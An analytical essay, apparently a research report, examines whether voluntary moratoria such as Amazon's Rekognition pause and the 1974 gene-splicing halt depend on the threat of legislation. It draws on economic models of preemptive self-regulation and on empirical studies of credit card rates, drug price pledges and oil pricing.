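# Do voluntary moratoria depend on the threat of legislation?

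## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

In a voluntary moratorium, people or organizations stop an activity for a fixed or indefinite period without being legally required to. Scientists have stopped whole classes of experiment this way, and companies have stopped selling products they were free to sell. A common view is that such moratoria hold only while participants face the threat of binding legislation, and weaken once that threat passes.

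Voluntary moratoria have been declared both with and without a bill before Congress. On 10 June 2020 Amazon barred the police from using its face recognition software, Rekognition, for one year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company wrote that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and that the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". There was already a bill, and Michigan Public (2020) reported that congressional Democrats wanted to limit federal law enforcement's use of face recognition. In July 1974, before Congress had any bill on gene splicing, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues throughout the world to put off two types of gene-splicing experiment. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) described a risk that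 was "potential rather than demonstrated" and did not mention legislation. Scientists everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Amazon's case seems to support the common view and the 1974 halt seems to count against it, but neither is clear-cut. Amazon said it had been asking governments for stronger regulation, and it is odd to call a law a threat to a company that asked for it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, paid for most of the American scientists' gene-splicing work and could have withheld the money.

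A legislative threat exists when those affected take seriously the prospect that a legislature will pass a binding law unless they restrain themselves. Senator Dianne Feinstein gave a clear example at hearings on disinformation in 2017, when she told the internet platforms that "you have to be the ones to do something about it, or we will". Álvarez Ugarte (2026) quotes her in *Ruling by bullying*, a legal study of how officials press internet companies. Under this definition, a bill that nobody expects to pass is not a threat, and neither is a law that will pass whatever the companies do, because restraint would not prevent it.

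Forestalling a law means restraining oneself so that a legislature does not pass it. Economists call this "preemption", which is confusing because in American law federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A company may also pursue both. If it faces several strict state bills, it may restrain itself to hold them off while it lobbies for a mild federal law that would override them. It could therefore publicly support regulation while the state bills still threatened it.

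Self-regulation means that an industry or profession writes rules and applies them to itself. It can take over when a moratorium ends. According to the National Library of Medicine, the scientific community regulated itself after 1974 under guidelines that an NIH committee wrote.

Political scientists use a broader phrase, the shadow of hierarchy, for the possibility of state intervention under which private parties make their own rules, even if nobody has introduced a bill. Álvarez Ugarte holds that officials always speak under this shadow. He accordingly defines a threat of regulation as any utterance or action, public or private, by which officials with regulatory power express or imply a wish that someone change their conduct. This definition suits his purpose of describing how officials work, but it is too broad for testing whether moratoria depend on threats. If every pointed remark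 by an official is a threat, then hardly any moratorium in a modern state took place without one, which leaves almost no cases for comparison. A definition based on what the affected parties believe at least distinguishes the time before a threat from the time after it.

A backstop is anything that would penalize a party for abandoning its voluntary restraint, such as a threatened law, a funding condition, a contract or liability in court.

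### Three claims in one

The common view combines three claims: that a threat of legislation starts restraint, that it keeps restraint going, and that restraint ends when the threat does. Each can be true without the others. Scientists might stop work because the research worries them, then keep to their rules for years because bills are pending, in which case the threat would have helped sustain restraint it didn't start. A threat could also start restraint that continues for other reasons. For example, a company might stop selling a product because of a bill, and never resume after the bill dies because its customers have gone elsewhere or its staff would object.

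A threat of legislation can be enough to sustain a moratorium even if the moratorium doesn't depend on it, because other pressures may also hold a party back. If a laboratory that resumed its experiments would both provoke a pending bill and lose its grant, the bill alone would be enough to keep the halt in place, but the risk to the grant would sustain the halt even if the bill were defeated. The claim that moratoria *depend* on the threat of legislation means that nothing else would have sustained them, which is a much stronger claim than that threats help.

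People who make the claim about AI companies do not always say which version they mean. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), a paper on schemes for marking AI-generated content, argues that where watermarking is costly or strategically risky, firms are unlikely to sustain their alignment with governance goals "in the absence of legal or institutional compulsion". This claim is about sustaining restraint and leaves open what started it. Institutional compulsion could also come from bodies that no legislature controls, such as a funder or an insurer.

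### The promise inside the threat

In "Legislative Threats" (2008), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck examines how a law that does not exist can change people's conduct. As Álvarez Ugarte relays the argument, officials make known what they want, those affected comply to appease them, and the officials may then feel that a rule is no longer necessary. Halfteck thought well of the practice because, in his view, it makes regulatory bargaining easier and cheaper and may produce better measures than a statute would.

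The arrangement works because the officials lose interest at the end. A threat to legislate implies a promise not to legislate if the other side complies, and without that promise there would be no reason to comply. But the promise is weak, because no court will enforce it and the next legislature may have different members. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, moved the default storage of its American users' data to servers of the US company Oracle to calm worries about its links to the Chinese government, but Congress passed a law against the company in April 2024 anyway. Companies that expect similar treatment have less reason to restrain themselves, however strong the threat. So a strong threat followed by weak restraint does not by itself refute the claim, because those affected may have believed the threat but not the promise.

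A related argument concerns agencies, which can write rules under their existing powers without a new statute. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argues that using threats in place of rules is best justified when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, and is much harder to justify in settled industries. If officials follow this advice, threats will be most common around new technologies, where scientists and companies also have the most reason for genuine worry. The threats and the worry will then tend to occur in the same years, making it hard for researchers to tell which led to a moratorium.

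### Bills that never pass

Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), who modelled how much information firms disclose under the threat of stricter regulation, start from the point that the threat may be enough to produce the behaviour the regulator wants. A bill that never passes may therefore have influenced companies, so the claim can't be tested by counting laws. A bill can die because companies gave its sponsors what they wanted, because companies lobbied against it successfully, or because it never had the votes. The threat produced restraint only in the first case, and the legislative record alone will rarely show which case occurred.

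The claim that voluntary moratoria depend on the threat of legislation is too easy to defend. If a law passes, a defender can say the threat was real. If the bill fails, they can say the threat worked. If there was no bill, they can say officials must have made the threat in private. If all three explanations are allowed, the claim can't be tested, because no legislative outcome would count against it.

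But each of these moves is sometimes right. Congress defeated SOPA and PIPA, two bills against online piracy, and major internet companies later adopted some of the provisions voluntarily, as Álvarez Ugarte recounts. Some readers will see this as restraint without a threat, others as a response to a threat that continued after the bills failed. Officials also apply pressure privately. Álvarez Ugarte went through 92 events of 2021 that a US district court had described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a case about officials' pressure on social media companies. He counted 51 emails, 14 meetings and 2 calls, against 23 public announcements of various kinds. He acknowledges that critics have called the court's account of the facts flawed, and an email asking a platform to do more about disinformation is very different from a draft statute. Still, since nearly three-quarters of the contacts were private,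 there is good reason to distrust any argument that infers the absence of a threat from the absence of a bill.

What rescues the claim from emptiness is that it has competitors, and that the competitors predict different things.

### Other reasons to stop

People may halt because they are sincerely concerned. Berg and his co-signers said they were, and they accepted that the halt would mean postponing or possibly abandoning some worthwhile experiments. If sincere concern is the reason, restraint should end when the evidence about the danger changes, whatever is happening in the legislature.

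A company may also observe a moratorium to protect its reputation. If so, it should resume the activity when the public stops paying attention. This motive is hard to separate from the threat of legislation, because public attention also prompts legislators to act.

An organisation may also halt because of pressure from people it cannot easily ignore, such as staff, customers and investors. Courthouse News (2020) reported that civil rights groups and Amazon employees had pushed the company to stop selling Rekognition to government agencies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* adds that shareholders had voted on proposals about the software on 27 May, two weeks before the pause. If such pressure explains a halt, the halt should last as long as those people care and have some influence over the organisation.

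A less flattering possibility is that the party gave up little by halting. A company can give up a product with few buyers, gain goodwill, and return when the market has grown. Sometimes the party could not have gone ahead anyway because the technique did not yet work. In that case, the useful evidence is whether it keeps its promise once the technique works.

None of these explanations excludes a legislative threat, and most real halts probably have several causes. But they imply that restraint should end at different times, and it is easier to establish when a halt ended than what motivated it.

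### Four tests

The same four questions can be put to every case:

1. Did the threat come before the restraint?
2. Did the restraint tighten and loosen as the threat grew and faded?
3. Did comparable parties who were under no threat behave differently?
4. Was there another backstop, such as a funding condition?

Timing is the easiest evidence to establish but the weakest. If a moratorium clearly came before the threat of legislation, the threat did not start it, unless firms had private warnings or foresaw a law. If the threat came first, the two may still share a cause. The 2020 police reform bill came out of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and those protests could have led Amazon to adopt its moratorium even without a bill.

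Whether restraint rises and falls with the threat is a better question, because it draws on several moments, and coincidence is less likely to explain a repeated pattern. But a halt with a fixed term, like Amazon's one year, may end because its term runs out. Pressure can also reverse direction as well as fade. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, a change that fitted what top officials were by then demanding. Someone who looked only for the removal of the old threat would miss the new one.

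The most valuable test, and the hardest to run, compares parties under threat of legislation with parties under no threat. Ideally, the same trade exists in two countries and only one is considering a bill. Comparing firms within a single country is much less reliable because a firm can free-ride, leaving the restraint to its rivals and still benefiting if that restraint prevents a law. Suijs and Wielhouwer found that in many cases firms in their model could deter regulation only by behaving differently from one another. A company that carries on while its competitors stop may therefore be responding to the same threat, which makes it a poor control.

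Whether a halt has other backstops, such as grant conditions or contracts, affects what the rest of the evidence shows. If a halt collapses soon after a bill dies, while these backstops stay the same, that is strong evidence that the halt depended on the bill. If the halt survives, the evidence is harder to interpret. The NIH funded the vast majority of gene-splicing projects in the 1970s, and in a field like that, scientists may keep to a halt after every bill has died only because they do not want to lose their grants.

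## Formal models of why a threatened law can make restraint pay

Since the 1990s economists have built formal models of legislative threats, mostly to explain why factories cut pollution when no law required it. The same reasoning applies to a moratorium if the activity given up takes the place of the pollution cut. These models generally assume that restraint costs money. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) assume that a firm has already taken every step that pays for itself, for instance by pleasing customers, staff or investors, so only a threat can make it do more. Because the models set these other motives aside, they can't settle whether moratoria depend on threats of legislation. They can show when a threat would be enough and how it can fail.

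### An offer with a law in reserve

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, asked whether a regulator and a polluter would reach a voluntary agreement (a negotiated cut in pollution that no statute requires) if a legislature might otherwise impose a cut. In the basic version, the regulator bargains with a single firm. If the talks fail, a law passes with a probability that neither side can change.

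SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, describes a game of this type with three moves. The regulator, who wants the greatest net benefit for society, first decides whether to offer the firm an agreement. The firm then accepts or rejects it. If there is no agreement, the legislature passes a law with probability p.

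A firm that rejects the offer expects to pay the cost of complying with the law times p, the probability that the law passes, so it accepts any agreement that costs no more than that. Suppose the law would require a cut of 100 tons at a cost of 1 per ton and has an even chance of passing. The firm expects to pay 50, so it will agree to cut up to 50 tons at the same cost per ton. If voluntary cuts cost 0.8 per ton, it will agree to cut up to 62.5 tons. SRCC assumes that voluntary cuts are cheaper because an agreement lets the firm choose its own method.

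The regulator also has a limit. If she rejects a weak deal, she can expect only the law's benefits multiplied by its chance of passing, so she accepts any agreement worth more than that. The table uses invented figures to show how the two limits change with p. The law would again require 100 tons, and each ton costs the firm the same with or without the law. The benefit of each additional ton falls steadily until it equals the cost at 100 tons.

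| Probability of the law | Smallest cut the regulator accepts | Largest cut the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 10 tons | 19 tons |
| 0.51 | 30 tons | 51 tons |
| 0.75 | 50 tons | 75 tons |
| 0.96 | 80 tons | 96 tons |

A deal is possible in every row of the table, and Segerson and Miceli showed that with one firm a mutually beneficial agreement always exists. Deals are possible in the table because the first tons cut are worth the most, so the regulator prefers a certain cut of 40 tons to a 40% chance of 100. Fleckinger and Glachant reach the same result in their own model and add that an agreement spares the regulator the trouble of getting a law passed.

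Where the two sides settle within the range depends on their bargaining power. At a probability of 0.51, a firm that can dictate terms cuts 30 tons, while a regulator that can dictate them gets a 51-ton cut. A small agreed cut may therefore reflect the regulator's weak bargaining power, even when the law is likely to pass. Segerson and Miceli found that the agreed cut is generally larger when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the two sides may agree on the cut that is best for society.

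### Just enough restraint to stop a campaign

Many moratoria begin without an offer from anyone. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that restrain themselves unilaterally. The firms first choose how much pollution to cut, if any. Consumers see this choice and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes effort and money, because people have to find out what the pollution does to them and which remedies would work, agree on a strategy, and pay for lobbying. If they do campaign, the firms lobby against them, and the spending on each side determines how strict the law is. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

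The firms know that consumers will weigh accepting the voluntary cuts against paying to campaign for deeper ones, so the firms cut just enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile. This costs them less than a law would, because consumers will settle for what they expect to win minus the cost of campaigning. The firms also save their own lobbying expenses. By the same argument, firms would choose the narrowest and shortest moratorium that keeps a bill's supporters from organising.

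How much the firms give up depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If it is very hard, the public never campaigns and the firms do nothing. As organising gets easier, the firms have to give up more. If it gets very easy, they may abandon restraint, because satisfying the public in advance would cost them more than fighting the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore conclude that a government may harm consumers by subsidising their campaigns.

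Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, put the idea in a formula. An environmental group can pay k to campaign for a law that would require a level of restraint M, and the law then passes with probability p. If the industry already restrains itself to level V, the campaign can gain only p × (M − V), and the group stays out if that is no more than k. To forestall the law the industry therefore needs

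V = M − k/p.

It will only go that far if doing so costs less than doing nothing and risking the law.

The industry may therefore restrain itself when p is low, risk the law when p is higher, and restrain itself again when p is higher still. In another invented example, M is 50, k is 5, and restraint costs the industry the square of its level divided by 100, so the law would cost it 25. If p is 0.125, a level of 10 is enough, and the industry restrains itself because that costs 1, against an expected 3.1 from risking the law. If p is 0.5, the industry would have to go to 40, at a cost of 16, so it would rather risk the law at an expected cost of 12.5. If p is 0.9, it has to go to about 44, but it restrains itself again because that costs about 20, against an expected 22.5 from risking the law.

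A threat that grows from slight to moderate can therefore end a voluntary halt, which makes it harder to test whether restraint rises and falls with the threat. If firms resume an activity while a bill is gaining support, this looks like evidence that their restraint didn't depend on the threat, but the industry in Lyon and Maxwell's model does the same when the threat is in the middle range. A defender of the claim could misuse this result to dismiss contrary evidence, so the explanation is credible only if someone estimated the costs before the halt ended.

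Lyon and Maxwell also consider an industry that doesn't know how costly campaigning is for the group. In many circumstances, greater uncertainty leads the industry to restrain itself more, because it wants to deter even the type of group that would campaign most readily. They suggest this may explain why a growing number of American companies were reducing greenhouse gas emissions in 2004, although the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory curbs. The more usual view is that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat, and *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) attributes this view to several scholars.

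Firms gain when they forestall a law with voluntary cuts, or they wouldn't make them. Maxwell and colleagues argue that consumers gain too, even though they end up with smaller cuts than a successful campaign might have won. If consumers campaign after firms have made some voluntary cuts, the law adds less than it would have without them, but the total cuts are larger and consumers spend less on lobbying. Consumers are therefore better off campaigning after voluntary cuts than campaigning without them. If they choose not to campaign after the voluntary cuts, they must prefer that to campaigning, so they are also better off than if the firms had done nothing and they had fought for a law.

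The argument assumes that neither side's lobbying does much to change how effective the other's is. Its benchmark is the law that a lobbying contest would produce. Maxwell and colleagues show that this law is weaker than the best one for society, because there are many consumers and each is tempted to leave the lobbying to others.

### Restraint that weakens the threat

So far the probability of the law has been fixed, but in practice someone has to get the law passed. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can raise the probability, for example by gathering evidence or persuading legislators that the law won't ruin the industry's competitiveness. The firm first chooses how much to restrain itself, then negotiates an agreement with the regulator. If they fail to agree, the regulator works to get a law passed.

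Someone pushing for a law works harder the more it would add to what the firm already does. Early restraint therefore reduces her effort and makes the law less likely. If the cost of her effort rises with the square of the probability she achieves, a firm that has already delivered 40% of the law's benefit makes the law 40% less likely than it would be without any restraint.

The effect of early restraint depends on whether the firm and the regulator then negotiate. If they do, early restraint weakens the threat the firm faces in the talks, and a firm would restrain itself early only if it expected a milder agreement as a result. Society therefore loses whenever a firm does this. Fleckinger and Glachant find that early restraint benefits the firm only if the regulator is a strong negotiator. A firm facing a weak negotiator will get good terms anyway, and early restraint would only commit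 it to do something even if the law failed.

If the two sides can't negotiate, the firm always restrains itself to some extent. Society gains because the regulator could still push for the law as hard as before, with the same chance of success, and if the law failed she would have the firm's voluntary restraint instead of nothing.

A company that announces a halt while a bill is pending may therefore be benefiting the public or trying to win over the regulator before talks on a mild code, and the announcement would look the same either way. The result also depends on what the regulator can influence. When Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator change how strict the law is but not whether it passes, early restraint makes no difference to social welfare. For a new technology that no statute covers yet, whether a law will pass at all is probably the larger uncertainty, so their main version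 seems more relevant.

In these games the regulator also knows what restraint costs the firm. If she doesn't know this, a firm has a reason to avoid restraint that it could easily afford. A company that halts a line of business and stays profitable has shown that a law would hurt it less than its lobbyists claimed. The regulator can then ask for a stricter law, and legislators who worried about the industry's competitiveness have less reason to resist. With the benefits in the table above, a regulator who learned that cutting a ton cost less than she had thought would want a cut of more than 100 tons.

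Firms sometimes have the opposite incentive. González (2011) models an industry in which the regulator can't tell clean firms from dirty ones and taxes them all alike. Clean firms pay for certificates proving they are clean, because a certificate earns them a tax rebate. A firm will therefore reveal that restraint is cheap if it gets relief in return, and hide it if the regulator would use the knowledge to tighten the rule. So some firms will do nothing even under a fully credible threat, and their inaction doesn't show that they ignored it.

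### A pause among three firms

A law usually binds a whole industry, so each firm has a reason to free-ride on its competitors' restraint. Segerson and Miceli found that this free riding makes a voluntary agreement less likely.

Free riding does not always rule out restraint. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, if all the firms made the pollution cut that would be best for them jointly, any one of them would do better by dropping out and letting the campaign for a law go ahead. A smaller cut can survive because it is cheap enough that each firm would rather make it than drop out and set off the campaign. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses a joint target, and found that some firms still have an incentive to take part despite free riding.

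In an example invented for this report, with made-up figures, three firms keep a voluntary pause. A firm that breaks the pause gains 6, and a statute would cost each firm 20. The probability of a statute is 0.1 if all three firms keep the pause and 0.5 if any firm breaks it. If one firm breaks it, that firm's expected cost from the statute rises from 0.1 × 20 = 2 to 0.5 × 20 = 10. This increase of 8 is more than the 6 it would gain, so all three firms keep the pause.

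If legislators care less, and the probability of a law after a breach is only 0.3, breaking the pause adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 to a firm's expected cost. That is less than 6, so the pause fails. The break-even probability is 0.4, at which the added cost is exactly 6.

The pause is still fragile at a probability of 0.5. The table shows what one firm can expect, depending on what the other two do.

| The other two firms | This firm holds | This firm breaks ranks |
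|---|---|---|
| Both hold | −2 | −4 |
| At least one breaks ranks | −10 | −4 |

Once one firm breaks the pause, the probability of the statute is 0.5 whatever the others do, so each of them gains 6 by resuming too. "All hold" is stable because no firm wants to be the first to break the pause, and "all break" is stable because no firm wants to return to it alone. All three are better off holding, at −2 each, than breaking, at −4. But they could end up at −4 without any change in the threat, because one of them made a mistake or heard a false rumour about a competitor.

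In this example, a firm should therefore hold only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that both of the others will. If it judges them separately, it needs to be about 87% sure of each. In a group of ten, with the same gains and costs, it would need to be about 97% sure of each of the other nine. Maxwell and colleagues point out that having more firms doesn't always make forestalling a law harder, because it may also change how strict a law the lobbying contest would produce, but the problem of trust does get worse.

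The example also assumes that the first breach causes the entire 0.4 increase in the probability of a law. If each firm that resumed instead added a third of that increase, one firm's breach would add only about 2.7 to its expected cost. Every firm would then resume regardless of what the others did, and all three would end up at −4, which is the usual free-rider problem. A legislature that wants a pause to hold should therefore react strongly to the first breach, however small the firm responsible.

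### Three limits

In the example, a firm keeps to the moratorium as long as its gain from breaking it is smaller than the cost of the statute multiplied by the resulting increase in the statute's probability. The threat fails if the gain is too large, or if the cost or the increase in probability is too small.

The threat must return if restraint lapses. The firms hold back because resuming would raise the probability of a statute from 0.1 to 0.5. If that probability were fixed, whether at 0.1 or 0.9, they would all resume. A pause can therefore survive a bill's failure, provided that the firms expect legislators to revive the bill after a breach.

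The threat is less durable than the models imply. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary restraint is binding, for example because firms have built it into their equipment, and Lyon and Maxwell treat it as an irreversible investment. But a company can reverse a moratorium with a press release. By then the bill's sponsors may have left office, and its supporters may have disbanded and have to organise again. Delay also helps the firm. If the statute would take three years to pass, the 6 in the example has to include everything the firm can earn in those three years.

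Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, analyse a policy in which farmers try to meet a water pollution goal voluntarily and face a tax if they miss it. A legislature could back a moratorium in the same way, by passing a law in advance that takes effect only if a firm breaks the moratorium. Without such a law, firms have to guess whether legislators would act. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* offers some reason to find a threat to regulate credible, because in some contexts a government does best to regulate with a certain probability, rather than always or never.

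The threat of a law also can't restrain a firm that wants the law. Suppose the statute would be worth 5 to one of the three firms because it would burden the firm's competitors more than the firm itself. This firm gains 6 by resuming, plus another 2 because resuming makes the statute more likely, so it has more reason to resume than if there were no threat. Since one breach removes the others' reason to keep pausing, this firm can end the pause for everyone.

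Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that businesses don't always want to forestall regulation. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon contrasts firms that use the state's coercive power to raise their rivals' costs with firms that voluntarily raise their own, and calls a sudden shift to voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious". Amazon, which had asked for stronger regulation of face recognition, may have wanted the law and may have hoped that its moratorium would help it pass.

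Finally, no plausible threat can deter a firm that has enough to gain from breaking the pause. Even if a breach made the statute certain, it would add only 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the firm's expected cost, so a firm that would gain more than 18 would still resume. Legislators could threaten a harsher statute, but firms may doubt that legislators would ruin an industry whose jobs and taxes they want to keep. A pause can also fail without any change in the threat. If a breach would raise the probability of the statute to 0.5, the pause fails once the gain exceeds 8, which can happen because the product has improved or because a firm that resumes alone would have the market to itself.

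A more valuable activity also gives firms more to lose from a ban if they treat the pause as temporary and expect to profit from the activity later. For these firms, the threat of a law may become stronger as the activity's value grows, but only if the law would arrive before they had collected the profits. If the first firm to resume can take most of the gain within a few months, a statute that takes a year to pass will not stop it.

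## Statistical studies and experiments on firms under threat

In the models, a firm holds back because its own conduct changes the probability of a law. Nobody can observe that probability, so economists who test the idea have to look for signs of it. Some pick an episode in which a threat arrived suddenly and compare prices before and after. Some compare firms that a law would hurt badly with firms that it would hurt less. Others use a proxy that they expect to rise and fall with the threat, such as the membership of campaigning groups. Most of these economists studied whether firms restrain themselves when a threat appears. There is less evidence on what firms do once the threat has gone, which is what shows whether their restraint depends on it.

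### Five and a half months of threat to credit card rates

At a state dinner on 11 November 1991, President George H. W. Bush said he wanted credit card rates to fall. One business day later, while the largest card issuers were charging 19.8%, the Senate voted 74 to 19 for a 14% cap. Hardly anyone had expected this. Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, searched major newspapers for "Bush and credit card" and found no matches from 1 to 11 November and 140 in the rest of the month.

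By 19 November, the banks' lobbying and a White House retraction had made the House of Representatives unlikely to pass a cap. Many members of Congress then backed proposals to study the market and return to the question after 12 or 18 months, so the issuers still had a reason to watch their rates. Stango dates the end of the threat to 27 April 1992, when an article reported that it was easing.

In 1986 and 1987, members of Congress introduced eleven bills to cap credit card interest rates. Most had a single sponsor, and all died in committee. In 1991 the largest issuers were still charging almost exactly what they had charged in 1982. The industry apparently ignored bills that it didn't expect to pass.

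The national average card rate fell by more than half a percentage point within a year of November 1991 and by well over two points within three years. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the threat from the effects of two other changes in those years. AT&T and other large companies from outside banking entered the card market and competed hard on price. Issuers also got better at judging which borrowers were risky, and began offering different rates to different customers.

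Stango therefore compared issuers with one another, using data on nearly 200 of them from 1989 to 1994. He reasoned that only the largest issuers could make a cap less likely by cutting their rates, because Congress paid attention only to them. The 20 largest did cut by more, by about one percentage point in 1992. The gap was in the same direction in 1991 and 1993, but mostly too small to rule out chance. This comparison is better evidence than the fall in the average, but the newcomers competed most directly with the large issuers, which would produce the same gap. Small issuers may have cut their rates because the large ones had, in which case the gap understates the effect of the threat.

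He got a cleaner test from share prices. An event study estimates how a company's shares normally move and attributes any departure from that pattern around a given date to that date's news. In the ten days after Bush's remark, shares in the large issuers lost more than 10%, while the whole market lost nearly 4%. Most of these companies had only about a tenth of their assets in card loans, so investors evidently took the threat seriously.

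Stango then looked at how share prices responded when an issuer announced a rate cut. Outside the threat period, these announcements had no significant effect, and rivals' shares fell slightly more often than they rose. During the threat, the issuer's shares rose by an average of more than 10% beyond their normal movement, and its rivals' shares rose by 4% to 6%. The rivals gained without doing anything, which is the free-rider problem from the models. But the issuer gained more than its rivals, so on these figures it did not lose by cutting its rates.

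The figures are probably too large, since they imply that a single bank's rate cut would have restored about as much value as the whole threat had destroyed. They also come from only three announcements, because two others followed Bush's remark too closely for Stango to separate their effects from those of the remark. Lobbying was weakening the threat over the same months, so good news from Congress in the same week as a rate cut would make the cut appear to have raised share prices. Stango advises caution about the size of the difference, but its direction is harder to explain away, because larger cuts raised rivals' shares during the threat and lowered them at other times.

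The issuers in his sample announced 18 rate cuts between 1986 and 1996. Five came during the threat, six in the six and a half months after it, and seven in the other ten years. So the issuers cut rates about as often after the threat as during it. At least two of the six cuts came from Banc One on 28 April, the day after the article, and the bank had presumably decided on them earlier. Even without those, the issuers did not quickly raise rates again, and average rates kept falling for years.

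Stango thinks competition from the newcomers may better explain the later cuts, and that seems right. Congress might have returned to the subject, but an issuer that restored its old rate in 1993 would have lost customers to AT&T whatever Congress did. If so, competition sustained the cuts that the threat had helped to start.

### Drug makers' price pledges

The threat to drug companies built up over about three years and took almost another year to disappear. Public discussion of health care reform increased around 1990 and centred on the price of medicines. In January 1993 Hillary Clinton became head of the new administration's health care task force, and leaks that spring suggested that it would propose price controls. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram 2006) reports that, by one measure, drug company shares lost over 40% of their value relative to the market in the year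 when the task force and the White House were drawing up the plan. The plan, published in September 1993, contained no general price controls. Its prospects peaked in October, and the reform was officially abandoned in September 1994.

In 1990 Merck, one of the largest drug makers, promised not to raise its prices faster than inflation. No other major company joined it then. By 12 March 1993 eight other companies had made the same promise, and the Federal Trade Commission later identified twelve more that did so that year. Merck made its promise when the threat of legislation was slight, but most of the others did so only when it was serious.

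On 12 March the industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for an antitrust exemption so it could hold its members to a common limit. The department asked why companies that had already made the promise individually needed a formal agreement. The association answered that an agreement would allow independent audits and a policy for dealing with companies that broke it. It described the limit as temporary, to end if the administration's plan was adopted. It did not specify what would happen if the plan failed, an important omission for the question of whether restraint outlasts a threat.

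The department refused on 1 October 1993. Maxwell and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their model that antitrust authorities should generally let an industry coordinate on voluntary pollution limits, because firms that would not restrain themselves alone may do so together. Price limits are a harder case, because a cartel would also want an agreement on prices.

The companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram collected the list prices of 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs in the United States. In the six months to October 1993, while the Justice Department was considering the request, companies changed 162 of these prices, counting each strength and package size separately. They raised 82 of the 162 by 4.2%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. No earlier half-year in the data had more than two increases of that size.

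The 4.2% figure was above the limit the companies had promised to observe, because consumer prices had not risen by more than 4.0% a year since July 1991. But it matches the rise in drug makers' own prices during 1992, which the association's president had cited in a speech that March. The companies may have used their own industry's past increases as their measure of inflation, which would mean they based their voluntary limit on the trend that had caused the complaint.

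To find out whether the threat caused this, Ellison and Wolfram compared companies by how much they had to fear from regulation. One measure was the average time left on a company's patents, since a company with long patents has more future profit to protect. The other was the share of its sales from drugs for the elderly, because the government could have controlled prices most easily through Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Companies that sold more to the elderly were more likely to choose 4.2%, though the statistical evidence is weak. In the same months of 1992 they had been less likely than others to choose an increase of roughly that size, so the pattern in 1993 was new. Companies with long patents were no more likely than others to choose 4.2%.

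Companies with longer patents did increase their campaign contributions faster, with a correlation of 0.80. But Amgen, a biotechnology company, had by far the longest patents and the largest increase in contributions. When Ellison and Wolfram considered only whether each company was above or below the middle of the group, the correlation fell to 0.39.

List prices are public, but buyers usually negotiate discounts from them. Ellison and Wolfram also had data on what buyers paid for antibiotics, and found much less sign of a common increase in those prices. They suggest that companies may have believed that restraint in list prices was enough to reduce the political pressure. For the 15 drugs in both data sets, list prices rose by an average of 1.5% every six months and actual prices by 0.2%. Similarly, a company under a moratorium could stop the version of an activity that legislators can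 see and continue the rest.

The antibiotic data also run past the end of the threat.

| Six months ending | Average change in the price paid | State of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| October 1991 | +1.6% | under discussion |
| October 1992 | −0.5% | an election issue |
| October 1993 | +0.1% | at its strongest |
| October 1994 | −0.2% | abandoned in September |
| October 1995 | −0.4% | dead for a year |
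| April 1996 | −0.9% | dead for 19 months |

Antibiotic prices did not jump back after the reform failed. They had also stopped rising a year before the threat peaked, and the data include makers of generic drugs, whom politicians were not attacking. The prices are therefore poor evidence that the threat restrained companies or that restraint outlasted it. An earlier paper, Ellison and Wolfram's *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, reports that companies with long patents and growing campaign contributions slowed their price rises more than their competitors in 1992 and again in 1994, when the reform was failing. In 1993 the two groups were hard to tell apart, perhaps because most companies had made the pledge by then. This pattern would fit the most exposed companies being the first to limit their price rises under the threat and the last to stop, but annual data are too coarse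 to show when in 1994 they stopped.

Eli Lilly, one of the companies in the data, helped to fund Ellison's work through a grant to the National Bureau of Economic Research. The results do not obviously favour the company, since the main finding is that the industry colluded after the government had been asked to permit collusion but before the government had answered.

### Oil prices and the evening news

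Both studies so far rely on a single rise and fall in the threat. Erfle and McMillan (1990) used a threat that varied within one crisis. They studied American oil prices during the price shock of 1979 and measured political danger by the amount of evening television coverage.

According to Ellison and Wolfram, the study compared large domestic oil companies, which could expect to influence government policy, with small and foreign ones. It also compared heating oil, whose price households notice, with a different oil that electric utilities buy and voters never see. When television covered the crisis heavily, the large domestic companies were more likely to lower the price of heating oil relative to that of the oil they sold to utilities.

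This design comes closer than the others to showing that restraint rises and falls with a threat. A general fall in the cost of oil can't explain the result, because it would have affected both products, and a change in the market for heating oil would have affected small companies too. But Ellison and Wolfram point out that television coverage may respond to prices, in which case it isn't an independent measure of the threat. Coverage also reaches customers, so a company that wanted to avoid public anger would hold down the price of heating oil at the same times, even if there were no chance of a law.

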